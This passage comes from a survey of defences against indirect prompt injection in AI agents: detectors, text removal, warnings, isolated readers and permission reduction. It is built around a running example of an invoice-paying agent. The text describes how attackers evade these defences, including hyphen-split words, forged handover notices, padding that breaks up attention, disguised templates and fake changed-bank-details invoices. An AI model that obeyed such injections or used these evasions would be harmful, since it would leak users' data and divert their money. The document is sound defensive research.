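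Attempts succeeded 34.37% of the time without the defence and 2.82% with it. Most of the attempts that got past the defence broke up words with hyphens and full stops, as in "se-nd", so that the tagging model missed them but the agent still understood. One submission out of 360 got through differently, by imitating an automatic notice that the job of cancelling an interview had passed to the email agent and supplying the message to send.

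After the study, Das and colleagues trained CommandSans* to handle the broken words and report an attack success rate of 1.69%. No attacker in the study faced that version, so the figure doesn't show how well it would resist people who adapt to it. The 2.82% is a rate per attempt, and an attacker who can keep sending emails needs only one success.

### Letting a model fall for the injection

PISanitizer, the method that Geng and colleagues propose, finds an injection by encouraging a separate model to obey it:

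1. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the document with an instruction to do whatever the document says. It produces a single token of output.
2. For each token *k* of the document, the software reads the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model drew on that token when producing its output. It averages the weights over the *H* attention heads in each layer of the model and takes the largest layer average, *s_k* = max over layers *l* of (1/*H*)·Σ_h *a_k*^(*l*,*h*).
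3. The software smooths these scores along the document, finds the peaks, and joins peaks that lie within about ten tokens of each other into one passage.
4. If the highest score in the strongest passage exceeds a threshold, the software deletes that passage and starts again, up to five times.

Wording that makes a model more likely to obey an injected instruction should also attract more of the model's attention, which makes the passage easier to find. On six sets of long documents, the attacks succeeded between 27% and 100% of the time without a defence and at most 4% of the time with PISanitizer. The method deleted less than one token on average from a clean document and took about 1.8 seconds. Geng and colleagues also wrote six attacks aimed at PISanitizer, including one that inserted the letter X ten times between each pair of injected tokens to break up the peaks in attention. None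 of the six succeeded more than 4% of the time.

On *AgentDojo* with GPT-4o, PISanitizer reduced attack success from 0.48 to 0.03, but utility without an attack fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Geng and colleagues examined the 13 tasks behind this loss and found that 11 depended on an instruction that PISanitizer had removed from the tool output.

In the invoice inbox, for example, a legitimate invoice says how to pay, as in "please pay by bank transfer to the following account", which is an instruction. PISanitizer's model is told to follow any instruction, so it attends to the sentence and the software deletes it. The agent then doesn't have the account details it needs to make the payment. One of the 11 tasks was almost exactly this case. News articles and government reports rarely contain instructions that the reader needs, which is probably why the long-document tests showed no such loss.

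CommandSans should cope better because the payment sentence addresses a person. When there was no attack, none of the three models in Das and colleagues' tests solved fewer of AgentDojo's banking tasks with CommandSans than without it, though there are only 16 such tasks. An attacker can exploit this tolerance for text addressed to people by writing to the bookkeeper instead of her agent.

### Asking a model, applying rules or rewriting the text

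PromptArmor (Shi et al., 2025) uses a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o to check whether a text contains an injection and, if it does, to copy out the injected words. Software then searches the original for those words and deletes them, using fuzzy matching to tolerate small errors in the model's copy.

This requires no training, and PromptArmor's published attack success rate on *AgentDojo* is only 0.47%. It did much worse on long documents when Geng and colleagues tested their own implementation, which they wrote because they found no public one. Hand-written attacks succeeded between 24% and 75% of the time, depending on the kind of text, and machine-optimised attacks between 80% and 100%. Geng and colleagues have a competing method, and their implementation may perform worse than the original. A general-purpose model can also follow the injection it is supposed to find. When Das and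 colleagues used GPT-4 to tag instructions in an email, the email included an instruction to skip anything between certain tags, and GPT-4 returned the text with the injection still in it. They kept their own tagging model small so that it couldn't follow instructions.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) removes text using fixed rules, without a model. The rules match the wrapper text of *AgentDojo*'s standard attack, sentences that address the agent about its task, dictated tool calls, forged markers that imitate a new conversation turn, and claims that a payee's account has changed. The software replaces most matches with a placeholder before the agent reads the text and keeps, as evidence, what the instruction rules removed.

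SPILLWAY uses the removed text as evidence when the agent later proposes an action. A separate check compares the destination of a payment or message with the user's request and with fields that tools return in a fixed type, such as an email's sender. It refuses destinations that appear only in free text, apart from a few that fixed rules allow. A local model can overturn these refusals because some are mistakes, for instance when the user asked the agent to write to an address in the meeting notes. The software never consults that model if the destination appears in the removed text. Lim and colleagues found that without the removal step, the local model approved a transfer to an attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

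In 2,847 attempts across three models and *AgentDojo*'s four task suites, the standard attack never sent anything to an attacker's target. This was mostly due to the destination check, as no attack succeeded when Lim and colleagues tested one of the models without the removal step. Removal mainly preserved useful work, raising utility under attack by about ten percentage points on the chat and travel tasks. The result is also weak evidence of how well the removal rules would handle other wording, because one of them matches the wrapper that the test attack uses.

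Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, avoid having to find where the injected text begins and ends. Their tool-output firewall gives a language model the user's task and the tool output, and the model rewrites the output without the suspicious content. With GPT-4o on *AgentDojo*, attack success fell from 57.69% to zero, and utility without an attack fell from 83.02% to 74.09%. Nine tasks failed repeatedly with the firewall, which they attributed to missing information in two cases and to the agent's own mistakes in seven. Unlike deletion, rewriting could also alter the text that remains, for example by changing a digit in an account number.

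Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, detect injections by showing a tool output to a model and checking whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the software can reject the output or ask a model to remove the words that triggered the call. A legitimate invoice might also be flagged, since its purpose is to get someone to make a payment.

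### Wrong boundaries and broken code

A method that finds the injection may still delete too much or too little. On average, about 20% of the tokens that PISanitizer deleted were legitimate text, and it left about 10% of the injected tokens in place. The leftover tokens rarely worked as instructions, but the loss of legitimate text mattered in some tasks. When the task was to write the next line of a program, the score was 0.42 on clean text and between 0.35 and 0.40 after PISanitizer had removed an injection.

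*CommandSans* errs by removing too little from difficult text. On material from the red-teaming study, about 97% of the tokens it tagged were instructions, but it found only 67% of the instruction tokens. A partial cut may delete the verb but leave the attacker's email address, which an agent looking for an address could still pick up.

When a rule finds a clause that addresses the agent, SPILLWAY removes everything from there to the end of that tool's output, to avoid leaving part of the injection behind. This works even if the injection continues in milder language. But if the bookkeeper's email tool returns all twenty messages as one text, a match in the thirteenth would also remove the seven after it.

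Malicious code is even harder to remove. On BIPIA's coding questions, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 35.5% of the time without a defence and 35% with CommandSans. Das and colleagues inspected the results and found that CommandSans had correctly removed the instructions but left the accompanying malicious code. That code contains no request to an AI, so a method that looks for such requests is unlikely to delete it.

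Deleting text can also break working code, for instance by removing a closing bracket along with an injected comment. *CodeSentinel* parses the code again after the edit and rejects the edit if the code is no longer valid. The system must then handle the file another way, most obviously by withholding it.

### False claims that contain no instruction

An attacker can mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. In an example from Geng and colleagues, a user asks which Python package to use for reading web pages. If a retrieved document states that a package called MalHttp is the best, the model may well recommend it. PISanitizer can't defend against this, because the document contains no instruction for its model to follow.

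In a milder version of the problem, the attacker injects an instruction together with some data for it to work on. PISanitizer reduced attack success from 0.75 to zero, but utility recovered only to 0.67, compared with 0.76 without an attack. It removed the instruction but left some of the data, which still interfered with the model's task.

The equivalent in the bookkeeper's inbox is an invoice that reads "Our bank details have changed" and lists the attacker's account number. The sentence is addressed to her and contains no instruction. If the agent believes it, the payment goes to the attacker.

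SPILLWAY's rule about changed accounts targets this trick. Lim and colleagues developed the rule partly from four examples in a set of machine-optimised attacks, then tested SPILLWAY on two further sets of 144 banking cases each. Attacks succeeded in 1.4% of cases in one set and none in the other. But the rule will also delete a genuine notice from a supplier that has changed banks. The genuine and fake notices may be worded identically, so telling them apart requires a check outside the document, such as a phone call to the supplier.

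### An agent that has already reasoned from the injection

Cleaning a tool output works best before the agent has read it. If the software notices the injection only when the agent proposes a suspicious action, the agent may already have written a plan based on the injected text. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore cleans the text and also erases the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it.

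CausalArmor acts only when the agent proposes an action that the operator has marked as risky, such as sending or paying. It then measures how much each part of the context contributed to that action. For a part *X* of the context *C* and a proposed action *Y*, the influence is

Δ_X(*Y*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*),

divided by the length of *Y* in tokens. Suppose the agent proposes to email the bank statements. Deleting the bookkeeper's request from the context barely changes the probability of that email, while deleting the thirteenth invoice makes it collapse. The invoice is therefore driving the action. By default, CausalArmor intervenes when some untrusted part has more influence than the user's request. Commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, so a smaller open model estimates them.

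A language model that sees the user's request and the proposed tool then cleans the responsible document. Next, the software replaces all the reasoning the agent has written since reading that document with a placeholder, and the agent decides again. Replacing the reasoning matters because the agent may have written something like "the supplier needs the statements before payment, so I will send them first". That sentence would remain after the invoice was cleaned, and the agent would treat it as its own plan.

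In the main tests, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time with the full method and 1.75% of the time when Kim and colleagues left the old reasoning in place, averaged over models and attacks. Utility without an attack was about 75% either way. In a harder test, the attacker could read the conversation between a shop's customer and its agent and rewrite the product catalogue to match. CausalArmor cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.87% to 3.65%, but it also lowered utility without an attack from 73.57% to 70.96% and made the agent take 38% longer.

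Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds at some point in a session of *T* steps. The limit is *T*·*M*·e^−(β+γ), where *M* is the number of harmful actions available, β is how strongly the model prefers the user's action when the untrusted text is absent, and γ is the further advantage that action has after cleaning. Both β and γ are differences in log-probability. With ten steps, five harmful actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.2%. With β + γ = 3, it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The derivation assumes that cleaning works, since it requires γ to be positive, so the limit isn't evidence that cleaning works.

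Erasing reasoning can't reverse an action the agent has already taken. Kim and colleagues also warn that an attacker could spread an injection over several documents so that none of them stands out. The invoice run could produce false alarms, because the account number for every payment comes from an invoice, and a legitimate invoice might outweigh the bookkeeper's brief request. Each false alarm would lead to one unnecessary cleaning, which would do no further harm provided that the cleaning model keeps the account number.

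### Whether current tests can rank these methods

Three of these methods have results for GPT-4o on *AgentDojo*. Each cell gives the figure without a defence, then with it:

| Method | Attack success rate | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommandSans* (Das and colleagues) | 34.67% → 3.48% | 69.07% → 77.32% | 46.89% → 63.75% |
| PISanitizer (Geng and colleagues) | 48% → 3% | 82% → 71% | 40% → 67% |
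| Tool-output firewall (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | 57.69% → 0% | 83.02% → 74.09% | 50.01% → 69.15% |

Without a defence, attack success ranges from 35% to 58%, even though all three teams tested the same model on the same benchmark. The teams probably used different versions of the model or the benchmark, or set up the agent differently. The methods' final scores differ much less than the scores without a defence, so the table can't establish which method is best.

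Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks are too weak for such a ranking. Their firewall is a single language-model prompt that they didn't tune for any benchmark, and it reduced attack success to zero on *AgentDojo* and on a set of customer-service tasks. If such a simple defence gets a perfect score, the benchmark can't show that another defence is better.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in how the benchmarks are scored. In some *AgentDojo* tasks, the injection overwrites information that the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attacker. Other tasks have overly strict checks. One requires the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right message and another one fails. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such faults, the undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from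 60.87% to 72.19%. Some of the harm that earlier tests attributed to injections therefore came from the benchmark.

Agent Security Bench had a more serious fault. It added the attacker's tools to those the agent had chosen for a task, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, attack success fell from 73.58% to 9.25% with no defence. The 70.25% that Das and colleagues report for undefended GPT-4o on this benchmark is close to the inflated 73.58%. The benchmark also measures utility by checking whether the agent called certain tools, so an agent can get full marks by calling every tool. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure utility, so a defence that deleted every tool output would score very well on it.

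To test two defences against stronger attacks, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked them on *AgentDojo*'s chat tasks in three stages, moving to the next stage only if the last one failed. They began with an existing attack from the benchmark. Next they used seven templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy background information, sometimes with an obvious fake injection as a decoy. Finally, a language model that knew how the defence worked rewrote the injection up to ten times, using feedback from earlier attempts.

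| Defence | After the existing attack | After the disguised templates | After the adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8% | 72% | 75.5% |
| Tool-output firewall | 0% | 12.5% | 30% |

The two defences differed by eight percentage points under the existing attack and by more than 45 under the full sequence. Under the full sequence, almost a third of the attacks eventually got past the firewall, so its zero on the standard test was misleading. Bhagwatkar and colleagues designed both the firewall and the attacks, so an independent attacker might find a different gap.

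The other methods were not tested against this sequence in the studies described here. Lim and colleagues used attacks that other researchers had written, some of them optimised against other defences, so the attacker could not learn SPILLWAY's rules. Geng and colleagues designed attacks against PISanitizer, but ran them with a single model on question-answering documents, where the agent had no tools to misuse. The attackers in Das and colleagues' study could watch CommandSans delete their words and try again, so its 2.82% comes from a harder test than most of the near-zero figures on the benchmarks.

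## Passing the content on, marked or through an isolated reader

Deleting a passage from an invoice can also remove the account number, and withholding the invoice leaves a supplier unpaid. Two other responses keep the whole document in use. Marking adds a warning or label to the flagged text, and the agent reads both. With an isolated reader, a separate model without tools reads the text and gives the agent only a narrow answer, such as the amount due.

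People use "quarantine" both for marking suspect content and for passing it through an isolated reader, but the two protect the agent differently. A marked injection still reaches the model that holds the email and payment tools, so the outcome depends on whether that model ignores it. An isolated reader keeps the injection away from that model and returns only a narrow answer, so the risk depends on how much an attacker can do with that answer.

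### Warnings in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode includes a detector that Anthropic calls a prompt-injection probe. It scans the results of file reads, web fetches, shell commands and external tools before they enter the agent's context. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the software passes it on in full with a warning that the agent should treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user requested.

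In the invoice run, the agent would receive the whole thirteenth message, including the white text, with a notice beside it, and could still pay the invoice. If it obeyed the hidden line despite the notice and tried to email the bank statements, the separate classifier that denies actions might stop it.

Claude Code also marks the work of subagents, which the main agent launches to do part of a task. Suppose a subagent reads all twenty messages and lists the payments due. When it finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. If something looks suspicious, such as an attempt to send out bank statements, the software puts a security warning at the top of the list and still passes it to the main agent. Anthropic added this check because an injection can take over a subagent partway through a task that was harmless when it began. The check on delegation is stricter because the classifier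 can stop the main agent from handing over a task at all.

Keeping the list preserves the subagent's work on nineteen harmless messages. However, the subagent may have written some entries after the injection took control, and a warning about its conduct doesn't identify which ones. To be safe, the main agent would have to check the account numbers against another source.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a checkpoint between a tool and the model. For each tool or type of attack, the operator chooses whether to block the output, flag it with metadata or wrap it in a structure that presents it as quoted material.

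### Delimiters and spotlighting

An older form of marking doesn't need a detector. The software puts markers called delimiters around every tool output, and the developer instructs the model not to obey anything between them. In 2024, Hines and colleagues proposed a family of such techniques called "spotlighting". Besides delimiters, it includes datamarking, which inserts a marker throughout the text to remind the model of the text's origin. It also includes encoding, which converts the text into another form, such as Base64, that the model must decode as it reads.

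In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) tested delimiters on *AgentDojo* with 949 pairs of user task and attack. The table gives the attack success rate without and with delimiters for two kinds of attack published by other researchers.

| Model | Message posing as the user | Forged conversation turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.62% → 38.15% | 17.07% → 11.91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.02% → 26.13% | 32.14% → 27.61% |
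| GPT-4o mini | 19.60% → 19.28% | 17.49% → 12.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.83% → 47.73% | Not tested |

Delimiters didn't help against messages posing as the user. With delimiters, those attacks succeeded more often on three of the four models, though the rise on Qwen3-235B was only about half a percentage point. Delimiters did lower the success rate of forged conversation turns, by about five points on each of the three models tested, possibly because a forged turn works by confusing the model about where the tool output ends, which a delimiter makes clear.

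These results don't settle whether marking works after a detection. The four models are from 2024 and 2025, and Lee and colleagues tested neither datamarking nor encoding. They also put delimiters around every tool output, so the delimiters didn't show the model which output was suspicious. A warning that appears only on flagged text gives the model more information, provided the detector is reasonably accurate.

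### What a needless warning costs

The argument for marking is that a false alarm does almost no harm, because the agent still has the whole document, and that a model is less likely to follow an injection if it has been warned.

False alarms probably do less harm when they add a warning than when they end the run. Liu calculated that PIGuard would raise at least one false alarm in 59.8% of *AgentDojo* tasks. The user would lose all of those tasks if each alarm ended the run, but only about 1.2% of all tasks if each alarm added a warning and needless warnings spoiled one in fifty of the affected tasks.

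An operator who marks can therefore use a more sensitive detector. Suppose again that the undefended agent follows half of all injections. Blocking with a detector that catches 69.4% of them leaves an attack success rate of about 15%. Now suppose the operator marks instead, lowers the flagging threshold until the detector catches 95%, and finds that the warning stops three quarters of the flagged attacks that would have worked. On these assumptions, the attack success rate is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 12.5%, or about 14%, so marking does about as well as blocking even though the warning fails a quarter of the time.

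But a detector can be too sensitive for its warnings to be useful. Liu found that some detectors flag more than 90% of harmless tool outputs. With one of those, nearly every document would carry a warning, and the model would learn no more from the warnings than from delimiters. Operators can at least avoid the worst detectors, because those that raised many false alarms on *AgentDojo* also tended to do so on customer-service records (rank correlation 0.67).

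The figure of one task in fifty is an assumption. The nearest evidence is about security instructions that are present in every run. In *INFUSE*, these lowered the utility of some models more than others. An agent that takes a warning very seriously might refuse to act on a supplier's payment details, and the task would then fail just as it would if the details had been deleted.

### Whether a warned model resists better

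The difficulty with the other claim is that the warning relies on the model that the attack targets. The warning and the injection are both text in the same context, and the model has to give the right one more weight. An attacker who expects a warning can write the injection to explain it away. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs agents and marks tool output as untrusted, but the paper doesn't treat the marking as a security boundary or claim any protection from it.

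Even so, models often resist better when told to be careful. *INFUSE* tested command-line agents on long tasks, such as repairing or deploying software, with injections in the files and terminal output they read. Adding security instructions to the prompt reduced average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. However, the average across the whole benchmark without defences was only 19.6%, so the 58.2% comes from a set of cases where attacks worked unusually well. Choosing cases that way can exaggerate the improvement.

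A smaller test points the same way but is inconclusive. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, attacked Claude Sonnet 4 with injections planted on pages of GitLab, a website for managing software projects. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence and 8% with a cautionary prompt, each plus or minus eight points. The test used only 12 attacker goals, so the difference could be due to chance. The prompt didn't reduce the agent's utility.

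Both studies gave the agent the same caution in every run, whether or not a detector had flagged anything. Anthropic's post on auto mode doesn't report how much its warning helps. The closest later figures are in the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, which compares attack success without safeguards and with the probes switched on. Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operated a graphical interface.

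| Model | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, without extended thinking | 17.44% → 4.11% | 6.21% → 3.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with extended thinking | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with extended thinking | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% |
| Claude Opus 5, with extended thinking | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% |
| Claude Mythos 5, with extended thinking | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% |

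These figures depend on both the probe flagging an attack and the response to the flag stopping it. If the probe flags a share *d* of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the response stops a share *w* of the flagged ones, the attack success rate falls by a fraction *d·w*. For Opus 4.8 without extended thinking, that fraction was 76% in coding. Since *d* can't exceed 1, *w* must be at least 76%.

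The system card says the probes flagged content but doesn't specify what the model then received. If it received a warning, as in Claude Code, the warning stopped at least three quarters of the flagged attacks that would otherwise have worked on that model. In computer use, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 40%, and 28% with extended thinking. The warning may have been less effective there, or the probe may have missed more.

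A persistent attacker also has good chances even when fewer attempts succeed. With the probes on, Shade succeeded at least once in 26 of the 40 coding scenarios against Opus 4.8 without extended thinking, down from 38 with the probes off. For Mythos 5, the probes made almost no difference in coding, with roughly 33 successes in 8,000 attempts, compared with 36 when the probes were off. The few attacks that work on a very resistant model may also be the ones the probe misses, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

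The effect of safeguards depends on their quality. In Anthropic's earlier tests of browser use, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones. Attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser fell from 31.5% to 0.08% with auto mode on, but this drop can't be credited to the warning because auto mode also includes a classifier that denies actions.

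A warning also does little against a false claim, such as a changed account number, because an agent that keeps to the bookkeeper's request will still pay the invoice to that account.

### Untrusted Content Masking

The isolated reader comes from an idea that the programmer Simon Willison called the "dual LLM" pattern in 2023. One model has the tools and never reads outside text, while another reads outside text and has no tools. Nikolić and colleagues apply this to agents that use websites. Their method, Untrusted Content Masking, works as follows:

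1. The owner of a website labels each part of a page that the owner can't vouch for, such as reviews, usernames and messages.
2. Before the agent receives the page, the software hides the labelled parts and puts a placeholder in place of each, with an identifier such as "merchant-name:3".
3. When the agent needs something from a hidden part, it gives the identifier, writes a question and chooses the type of answer. The types are true or false (bool), a whole number (int), a decimal number (float), a date, and one choice from a list (enum). For numbers, the agent must also set a minimum and a maximum.
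4. The isolated reader receives the hidden text and the question. It reasons briefly and then answers. The software discards the reasoning, checks that the answer is of the right type, and gives only the answer to the agent.

Two limits prevent the agent from rebuilding the hidden text piece by piece. It can ask at most five questions about each hidden element in a task, and a list can have at most ten options. Its instructions also forbid it from extracting words letter by letter.

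For each of the bookkeeper's invoices, the agent could ask for the amount as a decimal number, the due date as a date, and the supplier as a choice from the firm's regular suppliers. It could then take the account number from the firm's own records. None of these answers can carry the instruction to forward bank statements.

This method hides all outside content from the agent, harmless or not, without waiting for a detector. An operator could reduce the number of questions by masking only flagged documents, but the agent would then read any injection the detector missed.

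Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on ten websites they built, including a bank, an email service and a shop, with ten tasks on each. Half of the tasks needed hidden content. Three agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. The median cost per task rose by 5% to 84%, depending on the agent and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page.

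They also ran the GitLab attacks mentioned above against the masked agent. The user's task was to post one of two comments, depending on whether an issue mentioned critical data loss, so the agent had to get information from the text that contained the injection. None of the attacks succeeded, and the agent completed all the tasks. This is expected from the design, since a true-or-false answer cannot contain an instruction.

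The protection depends on correct labels. When Nikolić and colleagues left the one field containing the injection unlabelled, attacks succeeded about 6% of the time. Most website owners don't provide such labels, so the team also had a language model infer them from the page's structure with all the text removed. The model found all the types of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% of them on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. An email inbox is easier to label because email software already distinguishes the fields the sender wrote.

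### How much a page can say in three words

Eisenach and colleagues give an example in which the limit on the attacker is easy to calculate. An agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. It never opens a report itself, but calls a small program that fetches the page and starts a fresh model with no access to files, projects or the network. The program asks this model one question, "does this report a regression in the parser?" (a regression is something that used to work and no longer does). The program passes the agent only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply, a failure or a timeout as "unclear".

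Call the page *P*, the word *W* and the agent's later actions *A*. If the page can affect the actions only through the word, a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

I(*P*; *A*) ≤ I(*P*; *W*) ≤ H(*W*) ≤ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

Here, I is the information that one quantity carries about another, and H is the uncertainty in the word before anyone reads it. A choice among three words can carry at most log₂ 3 bits, whatever the page contains. Five such questions about the same page would allow about 8 bits. In Untrusted Content Masking, a list of ten options allows about 3.3 bits per question, and a whole number between 1 and 10,000 allows about 13.

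The bound holds only if nothing else about the call depends on the page. For example, if the agent could observe how long the reader took, the delay could also pass information. The bound also fails if the agent has a web tool and opens the page itself.

Even a few bits can cause a lot of harm. If the bookkeeper's agent asks whether an invoice is genuine and pays when the answer is "yes", one bit is enough to release £4,200. The bound shows that the attacker can't write the agent a new plan, but the attacker may still choose which branch of the existing plan the agent follows.

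### False answers of the right type

A hijacked reader has no tools to misuse, but as Eisenach and colleagues note, its answer can still be wrong. The attacker can make it return any answer of the right type. In the bug-report example, a page could make the reader answer "no" and so hide a real fault.

To find out what false answers could achieve, Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker who controlled every answer from the reader during the GitLab tasks. Most of the attacks it found only made tasks fail, but two had security consequences. In one, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a particular project. The project names are hidden from the agent, so it asks the reader about each project in turn and acts on the first one the reader confirms. A false "true" makes the agent invite the colleague to the wrong project. In the other, the agent adds the wrong person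 to a project because the reader misidentifies a username. Both attacks require the attacker to predict the user's task, and the second also requires registering a username that turns up in the agent's search.

Both attacks depend on the agent stopping at the first match. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about every candidate and treating two matches as a sign of tampering. The bookkeeper's agent could ask of all twenty messages whether each is the invoice from a particular supplier, and stop if two answers are "true". This wouldn't help if the real supplier hadn't sent an invoice that month, because the attacker's message would be the only match.

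Answers drawn from many items are harder to manipulate. If an agent asks whether each of 200 product reviews is positive, the reader handles each review separately, with no memory of the others. An injection in one review can change only that review's answer, so an attacker would need to control a large share of the reviews to change the overall result.

### Summaries, replies and other free text

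Some tasks need text that nobody can list in advance. Nikolić and colleagues tested 41 kinds of GitLab task, and agents declared four of them unsolvable with masking. All four needed free text, such as a contributor's name or email address. An email assistant would have this problem far more often. Yu and colleagues point out that an agent needs the whole body of an email to summarize it, and a method that extracts specific values can't separate an injection from the rest of the body.

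Letting the reader return free text removes the limit that makes it safe. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to summarise a supplier's complaint, a hijacked reader could write the injection into the summary, where the agent would read it.

Nikolić and colleagues therefore allow free text only after a person has approved it. The user sees the agent's question, the hidden text and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer before the agent reads it. With this approval step, the agents completed as many GitLab tasks as undefended agents did. The protection assumes the user won't approve a malicious answer, which is optimistic given that Claude Code's users approved 93% of the requests they saw. Nikolić and colleagues also mention the option of showing the agent the raw text and restricting its actions from then on.

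Text meant for a person doesn't have to pass through the agent. The software could show the reader's summary directly to the bookkeeper, or save the reader's reply to a supplier as a draft. A hijacked reader could still show her a false account number or a request for money, or write a promise to pay in her firm's name, so she would need to check the draft against the original email before sending it.

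## Reducing the agent's permissions for the rest of the session

Sometimes the agent has to read the raw text of a suspicious email, for example to draft a reply, or a slow detector flags the message only after the agent has read it. In both cases the injection reaches the agent's context, but the software can still limit what the agent does next. It marks the session as contaminated and removes the tools that could do serious harm, while the agent carries on with the rest of its work.

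Claude Code's classifier evaluates each proposed action separately. Restricting permissions replaces most of those evaluations with a single check of whether the agent has read the suspect text during the session. If it has, the same rule applies to every high-risk action.

### A rule for contaminated sessions

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, call this response "capability attenuation". They study injections that spread between agents through saved files and messages, and part of their defence is a rule with two steps:

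Read(*s*) and Untrusted(*s*) ⇒ Contaminated(session)

Contaminated(session) and HighRisk(*a*) ⇒ deny *a*, or require approval or another check

Here *s* is a source the agent reads and *a* is an action it proposes. An operator who wants the rule to apply only after a detector flags the source can replace Untrusted(*s*) with Flagged(*s*). The rule does not try to determine whether the text changed the agent's plans, because there is no general way to do so.

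An action is high-risk if it can preserve, execute or spread the attacker's influence. Zha and Wang's list includes writing to trusted memory, configuration files or scripts, sending messages, using a shell or the network, and changing permissions. The agent can still summarise, classify, extract and analyse. It can also write ordinary files, but the software marks them as coming from a contaminated session.

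Software outside the model enforces the reduced permissions, so the model doesn't have to recognise the injection. An injection can still change what the agent proposes, but it can't restore a tool that has been removed. This protection holds only if every high-risk action passes through that software. For example, an agent that loses its email tool but keeps an unrestricted shell could send the bank statements from the command line.

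The agent regains its permissions after a context reset, which restarts it without the suspect text, or when something other than the model lifts the restriction. Zha and Wang allow several ways to lift it, including validation by fixed rules, a digital signature check and explicit approval. If the bookkeeper's agent rereads the thirteenth invoice and concludes that it is harmless, the restriction stays, since an agent under the attacker's control could reach the same conclusion. The agent's summary of the invoice is also contaminated, so pasting it into a new session would contaminate that session.

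Zha and Wang report that their full defence stopped every attack they had demonstrated on one agent framework without disrupting legitimate work, but they give no figures for either claim. Nikolić and colleagues suggest a similar option for web agents, which could, for example, stop the agent from leaving the page, but they haven't tested it.

### The invoice run after a flag

Suppose the agent has paid twelve invoices when the detector flags the thirteenth message. The software could then change the agent's tools as follows:

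| Tool | After the flag | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading email and supplier records | Stays | The agent can't pass on what it reads |
| Writing a list of payments due | Stays, with a mark on the file | A person or a clean session can check the list |
| Sending email | Goes | The hidden line asks for this |
| Shell and web requests | Go | They offer other ways to send the statements |
| Saving to long-term memory | Goes | The injection could return in next week's run |
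| Making payments | Needs a check | The injection could change a payee or an amount |

Zha and Wang don't list payments because they are concerned with attacks that spread, so the operator has to add payments to the list. If the operator denies all payments, the agent can still read the remaining messages and prepare a list of the eight unpaid invoices, but nobody gets paid until the bookkeeper acts on it.

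The software could do better with a fixed check that allows a payment if the account number matches the firm's record for that supplier and the amount is below a limit. Invoices from established suppliers would then go through, possibly including the thirteenth, and an invoice from a new supplier would wait. An injection could still make the agent pay a real supplier too much or twice, but it couldn't redirect the money to the attacker's account.

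The software could also open a new session for the remaining messages and leave out the thirteenth. The new session needs a list of the invoices the agent has already paid, which should come from the bank's records because the old session's notes are contaminated.

How much a false alarm disrupts the work therefore depends on the task. If the bookkeeper had asked only for a summary of her inbox, the restriction would not have affected her. In a payment run without a check on account numbers, it is almost as disruptive as ending the run.

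Microsoft describes a version of this response in the documentation for its agent framework, using the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. After reading a malicious report, the agent can still open a private file, but the software labels the result as private and then blocks the agent from posting a public comment. It also blocks the agent from writing files. A setting replaces these blocks with requests for approval.

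*Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) measured the value of recovering after a refusal. It combines a check that rejects suspect actions with a "clean-room" step that lets the agent continue working. On *AgentDojo*, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed 1,640 of 2,240 attacked tasks. With the check alone, security was the same, but the agent completed substantially fewer tasks securely. The undefended agent completed only 9 of 120 ordinary tasks securely in this set-up, so the paper's figures are hard to compare with those from other studies.

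### Waiting for a flag or restricting after any untrusted text

Zha and Wang's rule and Microsoft's framework restrict the agent as soon as it reads anything from an untrusted source, whether or not a detector has flagged it. The idea comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security in which software labels each piece of data with its trustworthiness and permitted readers, then carries the labels over to anything derived from that data.

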